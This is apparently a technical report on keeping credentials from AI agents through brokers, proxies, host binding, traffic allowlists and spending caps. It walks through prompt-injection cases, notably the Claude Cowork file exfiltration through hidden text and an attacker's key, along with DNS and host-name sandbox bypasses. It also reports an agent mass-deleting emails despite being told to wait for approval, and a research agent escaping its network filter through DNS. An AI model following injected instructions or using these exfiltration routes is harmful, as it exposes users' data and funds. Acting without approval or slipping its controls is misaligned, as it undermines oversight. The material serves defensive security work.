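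If the check succeeds, the proxy inserts the secret in one of two ways. It can overwrite a header, such as the authorisation header, regardless of what the agent put there. Or it can search the request for the placeholder and replace it with the real value. Searching suits services that require the key somewhere unusual, such as Telegram, which requires it in the URL.

The proxy must limit where it looks for the placeholder, because the agent decides where to put it. If the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request to GitHub, an injected agent could put it in a public comment, and the proxy would replace it with the real token before the comment was posted. A domain rule wouldn't catch this, because GitHub is a permitted host. Infisical makes the owner list which parts of a request the proxy may search (path, query, headers or body) and describes that list as the security boundary.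 Anthropic provides separate switches for headers and body. Docker's standard method avoids the problem by overwriting a header, but its experimental custom secrets replace the placeholder anywhere in traffic to the chosen domain.

The proxy then forwards the request. It has to verify the real site's certificate, because otherwise an impostor on the network could collect the key.

The reply also comes back through the proxy, and some services repeat parts of a request in their replies or error messages. A well-designed broker searches the reply for the secret and removes it before the agent can read it. This has the same weakness as masking in OpenHands, since a service might return the value in encoded form. The search also misses any secret the broker has never stored. For example, if the agent asks a service to create a second API key, the reply contains a new working credential that the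 broker won't recognize. The owner can prevent this only by forbidding the request.

### How Anthropic and Infisical changed their designs

Anthropic adopted this approach after trying a simpler one. Its Managed Agents service runs agents on the company's servers, and at first it kept each agent's credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection then only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose those credentials. An attacker who obtained them could start new, unrestricted sessions and assign work to them.

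The company considered issuing weaker tokens but decided that this relied on guesses about what Claude couldn't do with them, and such guesses become less reliable as models improve. It chose instead to move the tokens out of Claude's reach. For external tools, a proxy now accepts a token tied to the session, fetches the real credential from a vault and makes the call itself, which is broker execution. For code repositories, the service uses each repository's token to make the initial copy, then builds the token into the link back to the server so that Claude can upload and download code without handling it. Whether this is safe depends on how the link stores the token. Git, the standard version-control program, keeps a token placed in a repository's address as plain text in a settings file, which any command in the sandbox could read.

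Anthropic later added proxy insertion for command-line programs. According to *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the sandbox holds only a placeholder, and the service attaches the real key to requests to approved domains at the network boundary. If the owner changes a key in the vault, running sessions use the new value on their next call.

Infisical has revised its product twice in a year. It released an open-source proxy called Agent Vault in April 2026 and a commercial successor, Agent Proxy, in July. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* says that the original had combined a secret store and a broker, which the company came to see as separate jobs. The successor had no store of its own and fetched secrets from Infisical's main product. By December, Infisical had deprecated Agent Proxy in favour of a new Agent Vault. Existing Agent Proxy services still work, but customers can't create new ones. The new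 Agent Vault issues session tokens that expire, and an owner can now restrict each service by request type and path as well as by destination.

In any of these designs, the agent must have no other way to get the secret. Infisical warns that an agent with read access to a whole folder of secrets can read the brokered ones in it directly. Its documentation also says that, by default in an earlier version, if a placeholder had the same name as an ordinary secret the agent could read, the agent received the real value and the launcher logged a warning. For credentials that Infisical generates on demand, the launcher by default refuses to start if the agent's own identity could generate the credential.

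### A test of insertion at Corvic

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an insertion system keeps keys where it should. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the system, and ran the tests in their own account. In Corvic's design, code in a sandbox names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the platform adds the credential to requests to that connector's host.

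The researchers ran 16 probes in September 2026 and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. In the positive control, code with no credential requested the logged-in user's identity from GitHub, and GitHub returned an authenticated identity. This showed that the platform was inserting a working key. Without this control, a sandbox with no internet connection would have passed most of the other probes.

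The researchers ran negative controls to check that the key went nowhere else. They sent requests to public echo services, which return whatever they receive, and found no authorisation header in the replies. A call to OpenAI's API failed for lack of a credential even while the GitHub connector was active. Inside the sandbox, none of the 20 environment variables contained anything resembling a key, and none of the 12 common credential files they looked for existed. They also tried two addresses where cloud machines can often obtain credentials, but the requests timed out.

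All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, but one of the connectors tested, for the economic data service FRED, didn't work. FRED requires its key in the web address, but the connector was set to put it in a header, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues count this as a functional failure with a secure outcome.

The failure also weakens the evidence from the FRED run. Nothing in that run shows that the platform inserted a key into any request, so the echo services' replies may have been clean only because there was no key to leak. The GitHub run is more convincing because it shows that the platform inserted a credential and that replies from unrelated hosts were clean.

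By its own account, the study did not test redirects from a permitted site, attacks that change the address behind a host name, or attacks by someone who controls the permitted service. It also did not examine Corvic's encryption or the separation between customers. The probes were fixed scripts, so the study did not test a model under an injection attack. The results support the limited claim that code in the sandbox could not find the key in the usual places or make the platform send it to a few other hosts.

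### CapSeal and broker execution

A proxy starts with a request that the agent has written and decides whether to add a key. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, give the broker more control. Their agent requests a capability, which is permission for one narrow kind of action, and receives a handle that works only in its current session. The process has six stages:

1. The agent registers a session over a local connection. The operating system tells the broker which process is calling, so the agent can't claim another program's identity.
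2. The agent requests a capability, naming the secret, the kind of action and its scope, such as the permitted host and path.
3. The broker compares this request with its policy. It grants the capability, refuses it or requires further approval.
4. The agent invokes the capability by sending the handle, the contents of the action and some data that guards against replay.
5. The broker checks the invocation, adds the secret and carries out the action.
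6. The broker adds the event to a log designed to reveal tampering, and can export a proof of what the log contains.

The agent proposes the scope in stage 2, so an attacker who controls the agent can propose a very wide one. The policy in stage 3 provides the protection, and the later checks would be pointless if it approved whatever the agent proposed.

The paper's example of an HTTP capability permits only POST requests to one path on one host. The broker checks the method, host and path, then the request's size and headers, and rejects any authorisation header the agent has supplied. It also compares the body with a schema, which defines the fields a request may contain and their types. If the body doesn't fit the schema, the broker refuses the request before using the credential. A schema can prevent an agent from adding a field for a second recipient, but it constrains only the form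 of the data, so a text field that accepts a customer message will also accept a stolen document.

The other kind of capability covers SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote machine and running commands there. The broker holds the login key, runs the command and returns the output. The capability specifies the host, the user, how the command must begin, and limits on the number of arguments and the amount of output. It also pins the server's own key, so that an impostor with the right name fails the check. In the request printed from the paper's experiment, however, the pin is only "ssh-ed25519", the name of a key type that many servers use. Unless the value was shortened for printing, it wouldn't distinguish one such server from another.

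Jin and colleagues considered and rejected a design in which the broker only signs SSH logins. Docker uses that design. Its sandboxes can request signatures from a key that stays on the host, but they can't copy the key. But an SSH signature proves identity at login, before the client has sent any command, so the signer can't check whether the session will list a directory or delete it. A use constraint therefore requires an enforcer that both keeps the key and can inspect the action. Signing works better when the signed message describes the action, as a payment does.

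The replay data consists of a sequence number that must keep rising, a single-use random value, and a timestamp. The broker accepts an invocation only if the session is active, the handle is valid and unexpired, the replay data is fresh, and the agent has calls left in its quota. The replay check stops someone from recording an invocation and sending it again. It does little against an attacker who controls the agent, since that attacker can make the agent produce new invocations with valid replay data. The scope, quota and expiry time limit what such an attacker can do.

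### What CapSeal's test measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines in which the agent had direct access to the secrets. They used fixed prompts and scripts, with real connections to local HTTP and SSH servers. Some prompts were meant to make the agent reveal a key, and others to make it use a key outside its permitted scope. The table gives the share of trials with each outcome.

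| Outcome | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Key leaked, HTTP | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Key leaked, SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Use outside the permitted scope, HTTP and SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate task completed, HTTP and SSH | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The HTTP leak rate fell from 1.000 to 0.000, which is unsurprising because an agent can't print a key it doesn't have. The table shows no other difference between the systems. The baselines leaked no SSH keys either, and no out-of-scope request succeeded in any system. The test therefore gives no evidence that CapSeal's scope rules help. They may well help, but showing that would require attacks that succeed against the baselines. The number of trials was also modest, at about 100 for each zero rate of unauthorised use, judging by the paper's 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.7%.

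The speed measurements are more informative. Over 500 trials per protocol, CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. The HTTP figure nearly doubles the time of a direct request, but only because that request went to a server on the same machine and took 0.160 milliseconds. The SSH figure excludes login time. In Maiti's deployment, a model took between 500 and 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so an agent's user would not notice the delay. CapSeal also added less time to HTTP requests than two rival designs, which added 0.232 and 0.736 milliseconds, but Jin and colleagues built simplified versions of those rivals themselves from public descriptions.

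### Clients and protocols that don't fit

Proxy insertion works when a program puts its key in an ordinary web request and accepts the proxy's certificate. Some programs use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a particular certificate or public key for their service. They refuse to connect when the proxy presents its own certificate. According to the documentation of devsandbox, an open-source sandbox, these programs include some cloud development kits and security-focused applications. The owner can exempt such a program from interception, but then the proxy cannot insert the key, so the program needs the real one.

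Request signing causes a different problem. Some services never receive the secret itself. The client computes a signature

σ = HMAC(*k*, *m*)

where *m* is the request, *k* is the secret key and HMAC is a hash function that takes a key. The service, which also has *k*, repeats the calculation and compares the results. A client that has only a placeholder *p* sends HMAC(*p*, *m*). The placeholder doesn't appear anywhere in that request, so the proxy has nothing to replace, and the service rejects the signature. The broker has to discard the client's signature and compute a new one with *k*, which requires code that follows each service's signing rules.

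Basic authentication, an old web standard, has a milder version of this problem. It combines a username and password and encodes the result, so a plain text search won't find the placeholder. Infisical handles this by building the whole header in the proxy.

Many secrets, such as database passwords and SSH keys, aren't used over HTTP, so a web proxy can't insert them. In Docker's sandboxes, only the forward proxy adds credentials, and SSH connections need separate network rules. The July version of Infisical's proxy also didn't support WebSockets, which web applications use to keep a connection open for messages in both directions.

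Infisical offers a gateway for databases and servers. As Infisical describes it, each permitted account appears as a port on the agent's own machine. The agent connects to the port without a password, and the gateway adds the real credential at the far end. This keeps the password from the agent, but the agent can still send any query the account allows unless the gateway or the database restricts it further. The new Agent Vault, still in preview, also covers databases and SSH. According to Infisical's *Agent Vault*, it logs each SQL statement and SSH command, which helps an investigator after an attack but doesn't by itself prevent one.

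When the other methods don't fit, owners often fall back on plaintext access. They can reduce the risk with short-lived tokens and a narrow traffic allowlist, but they lose the limits on use that only a broker can enforce.

### One program that holds every key

Moving secrets into a broker removes them from many exposed places and puts them all in one. An attacker who takes over the broker gets the keys of every agent it serves and can use them without any policy limits, whereas one who takes over an agent can misuse only the services that agent may reach.

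In Infisical's Agent Proxy, that collection can include every secret value in a project, because the proxy's built-in role can read them all. An owner can write a narrower role, but it still has to cover every secret that any of the proxy's agents use. One proxy identity can serve any number of agents, and duplicate proxies share the same identity. The proxy keeps the values in memory and drops an agent's secrets only after about ten minutes without activity. Because it decrypts web traffic to insert keys, an intruder could also read the documents and messages that pass through it.

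The broker is still easier to defend than an agent. It runs fixed code, so a prompt injection can't give it a new task. But it processes requests from agents that an attacker may control and replies from outside servers, and a bug in the code that handles them could let an attacker in.

Infisical recommends running the broker on a separate machine from the agent, because two containers on one host share the operating system's kernel, and a single flaw in the kernel could give the agent access to the broker's memory. Maiti's design accepts more of this risk by putting a small credential proxy beside each agent, though it adds a layer that intercepts the agent's calls to the kernel. Each proxy needs only its own agent's keys, so a break-in exposes fewer keys than one at Infisical's shared gateway would. The shared gateway is easier to manage and isolates the keys better from the agents.

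CapSeal's security claims assume that nobody has administrator access to the broker's machine. Jin and colleagues call the broker a high-value target and suggest running it in an enclave, though their prototype doesn't include one.

Kenney and colleagues point to an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In June 2024, the company disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for the applications they hosted there, and advised them to replace their credentials. The disclosure doesn't establish how many secrets the intruder copied or used, but users had to treat them all as exposed. They would have to do the same after a break-in at a broker. Short-lived credentials that the broker generates for each session would leave less to steal, provided the intruder can't also use the broker's authority to generate more.

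## Restricting a secret to allowed domains

A broker that holds many keys needs rules about where each one may go. The simplest rule is host binding, which attaches to each secret a list of the hosts that may receive it. If an injected agent asks the broker to send a GitHub token to an attacker's server, the broker refuses because the server isn't on the token's list. However, host binding protects only the secret. An agent can still leak a customer's file without using any key, and an attacker may be able to misuse a permitted host.

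### How OpenClaw binds a key to a host

OpenClaw's optional proxy for outgoing requests works this way. In the main example from OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, the owner binds an OpenAI key to `api.openai.com`. The agent's commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key only in HTTPS requests to that host.

Docker's placeholder is a fixed word, but OpenClaw's is an encrypted token that the proxy has to decrypt. Before decrypting it, the proxy checks a random password that OpenClaw gives each command and looks up the placeholder among the secrets registered for that command. It then converts the destination's name to lowercase ASCII and compares it with the hosts bound to the secret. If any check fails, the proxy refuses the request without decrypting anything, so a bug in the code that forwards requests can't expose the key.

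The host must match exactly, so a key bound to `api.openai.com` can't go to `openai.com` or any other subdomain, and OpenClaw doesn't accept wildcards. The proxy never inserts a secret that has no allowed hosts, so an owner who forgets to set them gets a failed request instead of an unprotected key. When a host is refused, the error message includes the command that would allow it. This is convenient for the owner, but the agent reads the message too, and an agent compromised by prompt injection could present the command to its user as a routine fix.

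Each command keeps the bindings it started with. An owner who removes a host from the list must therefore also stop any background commands, which can otherwise go on sending the key to that host until they exit.

OpenClaw replaces the placeholder anywhere in a request to a bound host, including the body, so an injected agent can still leak a GitHub token through a public comment. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox that prevents this by binding each secret to one header as well as to exact hosts. In an automated test, the bound host received the real key in the permitted header, and the proxy refused a request with the same placeholder in a different header.

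### Restricting traffic as well as secrets

Host binding does not restrict requests that carry no secret. By default, a prompt-injected agent behind OpenClaw's proxy can read a contract from the disk and upload it to any server. A traffic allowlist prevents this by limiting which hosts the agent can contact. Once the owner sets one, which OpenClaw treats as a separate setting, the proxy forwards requests only to the listed hosts, hosts bound to one of the command's secrets, and hosts the owner has exempted from interception.

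The table compares the two rules, assuming that all traffic passes through the proxy. In the last column, the proxy inserts any secret into a request to any listed host.

| What an injected agent tries | Host binding only | Traffic allowlist only |
|---|---|---|
| Send a GitHub token to an unlisted server | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a GitHub token to another listed service | Blocked | Allowed |
| Send a document to an unlisted server | Allowed | Blocked |
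| Send a document to a listed service | Allowed | Allowed |

AgentSecrets (2026), an open-source credential proxy, resembles the approach in the last column. According to its documentation, each workspace has one list of allowed domains, and the proxy checks that list before it retrieves a secret. If nothing else restricts each key to its own service, an agent compromised by prompt injection could send the company's Stripe key to any other domain on the list.

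*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) argues that traffic allowlists are impractical for general retrieval tools, which are useful because they can draw on many sources. An agent that is only allowed to read pages can still leak data by encoding a stolen document in the address of a page it requests. Many interfaces shorten long addresses, so a user watching the agent may not notice.

As a compromise, Ghosh's sandbox holds a connection to an unlisted host for up to two minutes while waiting for a person's approval, and it limits how many approvals an agent can request. This suits a coding agent that occasionally needs a new site better than a research agent that opens hundreds.

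### Adding method, path and content

A key bound to `api.github.com` can be used there for anything GitHub allows it to do, including deleting code. Finer rules limit which requests an agent can make. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, has several levels of these rules, and its *Policy Schema Reference* uses GitHub's API for many of its examples.

Every web request has a method. GET normally retrieves data, POST, PUT and PATCH create or change it, and DELETE removes it. OpenShell's read-only setting permits only GET and two other harmless methods, which prevents changes but still lets the agent read every private repository the token covers. A path rule such as `/repos/<owner>/<repo>/**` narrows access to one repository, because GitHub puts the owner and repository in the address.

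GitHub has a second interface, which uses the query language GraphQL. Every request goes to the same address, and its body specifies the operation, such as reading an issue or deleting a repository, so method and path rules can't distinguish these operations. OpenShell therefore parses the body, which lets the owner permit all queries but only the changes they list, such as creating an issue or adding a comment.

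A schema for the request body, like the one Jin and colleagues use in CapSeal, restricts requests further. On GitHub, a PATCH request to an issue's address can correct the issue's title or close the issue, depending on the fields in the body. A schema that permits only the title and description fields prevents the agent from closing issues.

| Rule added | What it newly excludes | What the owner must maintain |
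|---|---|---|
| Host | Sending the token to other sites | A short list that rarely changes |
| Method | Changes through the ordinary API | An exception for each task that writes |
| Path | Other repositories | An entry for each repository or type of address |
| GraphQL operation | Changes the owner hasn't named | A name for each new action |
| Body schema | Unneeded fields in a permitted request | A schema for each request, updated when GitHub changes it |

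NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* illustrates the work involved. A user asks Claude Code to upload a small script, and the default read-only policy blocks the request. The user pastes the reason for the refusal into a second coding agent outside the sandbox, which drafts a wider policy for the user to review. To permit uploads to one repository, the example policy has separate rules for Git's own protocol, the ordinary API and GraphQL.

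The example also has gaps that a reviewer could easily miss. Its GraphQL rules forbid changes to branch protection, which guards important branches against unwanted edits, but its rule for the ordinary API permits every method under the repository's path, including the address for changing branch protection. The GraphQL rules also don't name a repository, so queries and comments can reach any repository the token covers, although NVIDIA describes the policy as denying access to unlisted ones. An entry for Python's package tools lists `api.github.com` without a protocol. According to the schema, OpenShell then passes the traffic through uninspected, so a Python script could avoid the path rules.

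Mistakes in rules that forbid particular requests are also easy to miss. One example in NVIDIA's reference permits most changes on GitHub but is meant to block reviews of proposed code with the pattern `/repos/*/pulls/*/reviews`. A single star conventionally matches one part of an address, but GitHub's addresses have two parts between `repos` and `pulls`, the owner and the repository. If OpenShell follows this convention, the rule never matches and the agent can post reviews. Someone would soon notice the same mistake in a rule that permits requests, because it would block legitimate work, but in a rule that forbids them it has no visible effect until an agent makes a forbidden request.

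An owner can also limit how often an operation happens. OneCLI, another credential proxy, can cap email deletions at three per hour. Its example is a director of AI alignment at Meta who had told an agent not to act without approval, then had to run to a computer to stop it from mass-deleting emails. A cap would have reduced the damage, provided it counted the agent's deletions. A limit on DELETE requests would miss the Gmail API call that deletes many messages in one POST request.

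### Host names that programs read differently

A wildcard such as `*.example.com` saves an owner from listing every subdomain, but the owner may not control them all. Any GitHub user, for instance, can have a subdomain of `github.io`, GitHub's hosting domain. OpenShell accepts wildcards only in the first part of a domain name and rejects patterns as broad as `*.com`.

Before version 1.0.111, Claude Code's web-fetching tool checked only whether an address began with a trusted domain, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026). An attacker could register a longer domain that started the same way, and Claude Code could then contact it without asking the user.

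Claude Code's network sandbox had the opposite problem. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a specially formed host name that ended in a permitted domain, so the filter approved it. The operating system stopped reading the name partway and connected to the attacker's host. Aonan Guan traced the flaw to the sandbox's general release in October 2025. Anthropic found and fixed it in March 2026, shortly before Guan reported it.

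A client that sends an HTTPS request through a proxy names the destination host three times, first when it asks the proxy for a connection, then when it sets up encryption, and again inside the encrypted request. If these names differ, a request approved for one site may reach another. Ghosh's proxy requires the first two names to match and refuses connections that hide the second.

The proxy also checked the name inside the request, but fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs, found a form of address that passed the check while naming another site. The proxy would insert the real key into such a request, and some servers might have forwarded it to that site. This was one of nine flaws that fuzzing found, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh has fixed them all. A proxy avoids most such mistakes if it converts names to one standard form, compares whole names and rejects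 any request whose names differ.

### Redirects and DNS changes

A permitted site can reply with a redirect to a host that nobody approved. If the broker follows the redirect with the key still attached, that host receives the key. OpenClaw's proxy doesn't follow redirects. The client has to send a new request, which must pass the same checks, and the proxy blocks the request if it still contains the placeholder and the key isn't bound to the new host.

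A list of host names also depends on the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. Whoever controls a domain can change its address between the proxy's check and its connection, a trick called DNS rebinding. The new address might belong to a machine inside the company's network, or to the metadata service that gives programs on a cloud server their credentials. Ghosh's proxy looks up the name once, refuses private and metadata addresses, and connects to the address it checked. It also refuses the host machine's own addresses, but on many cloud servers the owner must add the public address by hand because the machine can't detect it.

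An attacker might also take over the DNS of a permitted service. OpenClaw warned in an earlier version of its documentation that this could redirect a bound host name, because the proxy checks the name, not the address behind it. Certificate checks stop an impostor who has only tampered with the local network's DNS. But an attacker who controls the domain's real DNS records can usually obtain a valid certificate, because certificate authorities accept that control as proof of ownership. OpenClaw recommends separate network rules or process isolation where this is a concern.

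A DNS lookup can leak data even if the proxy blocks the connection that follows. An attacker who owns a domain can get the agent to look up a subdomain whose name encodes a stolen document, and the lookup delivers that name to the attacker's DNS server. Ghosh cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which the network filter didn't cover. In Ghosh's design, the sandbox can't make DNS queries, and the proxy looks up an unlisted name only after a person approves it.

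### Services that send the key back

According to OpenClaw, its proxy doesn't stop a permitted service from repeating the key in its reply. AgentSecrets searches replies for the key and replaces it with a marker. Ghosh's proxy searches for the key as plain text and in four common encodings. It also refuses partial replies from hosts with a bound secret, because an agent could use them to collect the key in pieces.

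Fuzzing found two bugs in this search. The proxy forwarded replies with certain invalid status codes without searching them, and the marker that replaced a secret could combine with the surrounding characters to recreate it. Ghosh fixed both, but the search still recognises only the encodings it was written for. It is more reliable to bind the key only to hosts that don't echo requests, or to use path rules that exclude the addresses that do.

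### Programs that ignore the proxy

A program that ignores OpenClaw's proxy settings bypasses the traffic allowlist but still has only the placeholder. OpenClaw therefore relies mainly on host binding and uses the allowlist as an additional layer of defence.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls. It ranks three remedies for built-in tools that could bypass the gateway. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration for such tools. A stronger one is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The paper ranks a credential broker highest, because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no secrets to steal. However, the closed network protects documents better, because a broker doesn't control files the agent can already read.

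Pluto Security tested the closed-network approach from inside Anthropic's Managed Agents service. Its researchers removed the proxy settings and tried to connect directly to public addresses, but a firewall blocked every attempt. The sandbox also had no working DNS, and the proxy required a valid token with each request. The researchers found no way around these controls, although they note that an agent may be able to reach some of Anthropic's own infrastructure even if the owner hasn't listed it.

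Ghosh's sandbox goes further by giving the agent's virtual machine no network card, so the machine's only route out is a channel to the proxy on the host. The system passed all 13 end-to-end checks, but these were scripted, and nobody has yet tested it with a capable agent trying to escape.

### Protections that are off

Many of these protections do nothing until an owner turns them on. OpenClaw's proxy is off by default, and turning it on doesn't restrict traffic that carries no secret. Managed Agents gave new agents unrestricted internet access when Pluto Security examined it in April 2026, so the network controls that withstood Pluto's tests applied only if the owner had chosen a limited mode. OpenShell has an audit setting that logs forbidden requests but lets them through.

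An empty allowlist can be confused with a missing one. In OpenClaw, an empty traffic allowlist is the strictest setting, while leaving the setting out permits everything. Anthropic's sandbox software once got this distinction wrong. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), versions before 0.0.16 didn't properly enforce the network sandbox if the owner had listed no allowed domains, so an owner who wanted to block all traffic could get no protection. The flaw affected Claude Code from 20 October to 26 November 2025. Guan objected that the public notice named only the underlying library, which most Claude Code users had never heard of.

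Software can avoid some of these failures by refusing to run without its protection. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* explains that, by default, the company's Hermes agent won't start its Docker sandbox if the owner has enabled the proxy but it isn't running. An owner can change this, but the sandbox then receives the real credentials whenever the proxy is unavailable. Owners can also test their settings, ideally after every update, by sending a request that the policy should block. Sending a permitted request wouldn't show whether the filter is working, because it would succeed either way.

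### How files left Claude Cowork

Even a correctly enforced allowlist can let data out through a host it permits. This happened in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could contact only a short list of domains, including `api.anthropic.com`, the Anthropic API that Cowork needs.

Johann Rehberger reported the underlying problem in 2025, before Cowork existed. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how hidden instructions could make Claude's code-running tool send a user's data out through Anthropic's API. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that the attack could send up to 30 MB per file. Anthropic first classed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability, but later accepted that such reports were in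 scope. It initially advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected.

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor showed that the same attack worked on Cowork. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents, then adds a file found online that appears to contain instructions for analysing property data. The file also contains text too small and pale to see, including an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account.

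When the user asks for an analysis, Claude follows the hidden text and uploads the largest file it can find to Anthropic's file storage, using the attacker's key. Cowork never asks the user for approval. The file, a loan estimate with financial details and partial social security numbers, is now in the attacker's account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it. PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a similar attack also worked on Opus 4.5, which was then much better at resisting injections.

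TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine. In its later account of the incident, Anthropic stresses that the allowlist worked as designed. The proxy checked the destination, found an approved domain and let the request through. Host binding wouldn't have prevented the attack, which didn't use any of the user's secrets.

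Anthropic concluded that the allowlist, which it had thought of as a filter on destinations, is better understood as a grant of capabilities, because an agent allowed to contact a domain can use every function available there. When Anthropic permitted `api.anthropic.com` so that Cowork could reach the model, it also permitted uploads to anybody's Anthropic account. A lab test by the security company Darktrace, described in Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*, provided further evidence that allowing a domain permits more when its API also stores text.

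Some permitted hosts can pass data to hosts that aren't on the list. Ghosh's example is a public server that downloads packages for the programming language Go from whatever site a request names. An agent allowed to contact that server can send data through it to an attacker's domain. The only remedy Ghosh offers is to leave such servers off the list, which makes it harder for the agent to install software.

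Anthropic didn't have that option with its own API, so it added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy inspects requests to the API and accepts only those carrying the token issued to that session, so it rejects an attacker's key even though the destination is permitted. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

Host binding limits which hosts may receive a given credential, whereas Anthropic's fix limits which credentials a given host may receive. A broker that only looks for placeholders doesn't enforce this second limit, because an attacker's key contains no placeholder for it to check. A broker that always overwrites the authorisation header does enforce it, provided the service won't accept a key elsewhere in the request. With either Anthropic's fix or an overwritten header, files that an injected agent uploads go to the user's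 own account, although the agent may still do harm there with the user's credential.

Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. But a proxy inside the virtual machine runs alongside code that an attacker may control. Ghosh rejected that arrangement for Tracekit Box because malicious code that gains full control of the machine can shut down or deceive a monitor there. A proxy on the user's computer but outside the virtual machine could check the same session token and would be harder for such code to attack.

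## Spending caps

An agent under an attacker's control can waste or steal money without sending a payment key anywhere it shouldn't go. Host binding restricts the key to the payment service, and a spending cap limits how much the agent can spend there, which host binding doesn't do. The broker can check a domain from a single request, but to enforce most caps it also needs a running total of what the agent has already spent.

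A cap per transaction limits the size of each payment and doesn't require a running total. It gives little protection alone, because an attacker can split a large theft into many small payments. A cap per period limits total spending over a day, week or month, and a total cap limits it over the credential's lifetime. Owners can combine these caps. In an example from Cross River's *Velocity controls*, a bank's documentation for payment cards, a card with limits of $500 a day and $1,000 in total stops working after $1,000 of spending, even if some of that day's limit remains.

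### Where the counter sits

A broker can track spending itself, which lets it cap spending on services that have no caps of their own. It must then handle every payment. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a payment protocol for agents, explicitly assumes that the agent can reach the signing key only through the program that checks the policy. That program keeps its counters where the agent can't write, and reads the amount from the transaction instead of relying on the agent's figure. The owner has to trust the broker's code and clock, and the stored count needs protection against rollback. If someone steals the key, the thief's payments can bypass the broker.

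The service provider can also limit usage or spending. MetaMask's *Rate limits* describes a daily limit on an API key, intended partly to contain the cost of a leak. OpenRouter gives access to many companies' models, and its *Limits* describes a credit limit for each key. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, its limits apply to a project or a whole organisation, and don't stop traffic unless the owner also turns on enforcement.

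An owner who uses a provider's cap relies on the provider to count spending accurately and quickly. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed a hard limit. According to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Google's project caps have a delay of about ten minutes, and customers pay for any excess. If an attacker spends at a rate *r* and the provider reacts after a delay *d*, the excess is about *r* × *d*. METR's thief averaged roughly $20 a minute, so a ten-minute delay would have added about $200, but an attacker who knew of the delay could spend much faster.

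The third option is a smart-contract wallet, which holds money on a blockchain and releases it under fixed rules. The count of what has been spent is kept on the blockchain, so someone who takes over the agent or its broker can't reset it. The cap covers only money in that wallet, and the owner must trust the contract's code, the blockchain and whoever can change the wallet's policy.

### Calculating the worst loss

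Suppose a cap allows spending of *C* in each fixed window of length *W*, and an attacker controls the agent for a time *T*. The attacker can spend *C* in every window that the compromise touches. It can start near the end of one window and finish early in another, so

loss ≤ *C* × (⌈*T*/*W*⌉ + 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Take a cap of $100 a day that resets at midnight. An attacker gains control at 23:00 on Monday, and the owner finds out 60 hours later, at 11:00 on Thursday. The attacker can spend $100 on each of the four days, or $400.

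A sliding window removes the extra $100. At each request, the broker adds up the spending of the previous 24 hours, so no 24-hour stretch can contain more than $100. The 60 hours divide into three stretches of at most 24 hours, which gives

loss ≤ *C* × ⌈*T*/*W*⌉

or $300. The attacker can reach this by spending $100 on Monday at 23:00 and again just after 23:00 on Tuesday and Wednesday.

| Time until discovery | Fixed daily window | Sliding 24-hour window |
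|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $200 | $100 |
| 24 hours | $200 | $100 |
| 60 hours | $400 | $300 |
| 7 days | $800 | $700 |

The choice between a fixed and a sliding window matters most when the compromise is short. If a $100 daily cap resets at midnight, an attacker can spend $100 at 23:59 and another $100 at 00:01. Reset times are often public. OpenRouter's *CreateKeysLimitReset*, for example, puts them at midnight UTC. Wang's protocol uses sliding windows for its daily and weekly limits but a calendar month for its monthly limit. A sliding window takes more storage because the broker must keep the time and amount of each recent payment instead of one total.

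The length of the window matters more than whether it slides. OpenAI's limits and the caps described in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* are monthly. An owner who expects to spend $100 a day has to set a monthly cap of about $3,000, and a thief could spend all of it in an afternoon. If the theft spans the monthly reset, the loss could reach $6,000. It makes sense to use both a daily cap in the broker, which reduces the damage from a deceived agent, and the provider's monthly cap, which still limits the loss from a stolen key.

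If one credential has several caps, the lowest bound applies. Adding a sliding weekly cap of $250 to the $100 daily cap would reduce the worst loss over 60 hours from $300 to $250.

### Caps that add up

Caps on separate secrets add up. Suppose an agent can use five keys, each with its own $100 daily cap that resets at a fixed time. Because 60 hours can overlap four daily periods, the worst loss in that time is $2,000, even though no key has exceeded its limit. An owner can prevent this with a shared cap, but then one counter has to track spending across all five keys. Card issuers can do this for their own cards. In Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a limit on a cardholder covers all of that person's cards, and a replacement card inherits the spending of the card it replaces.

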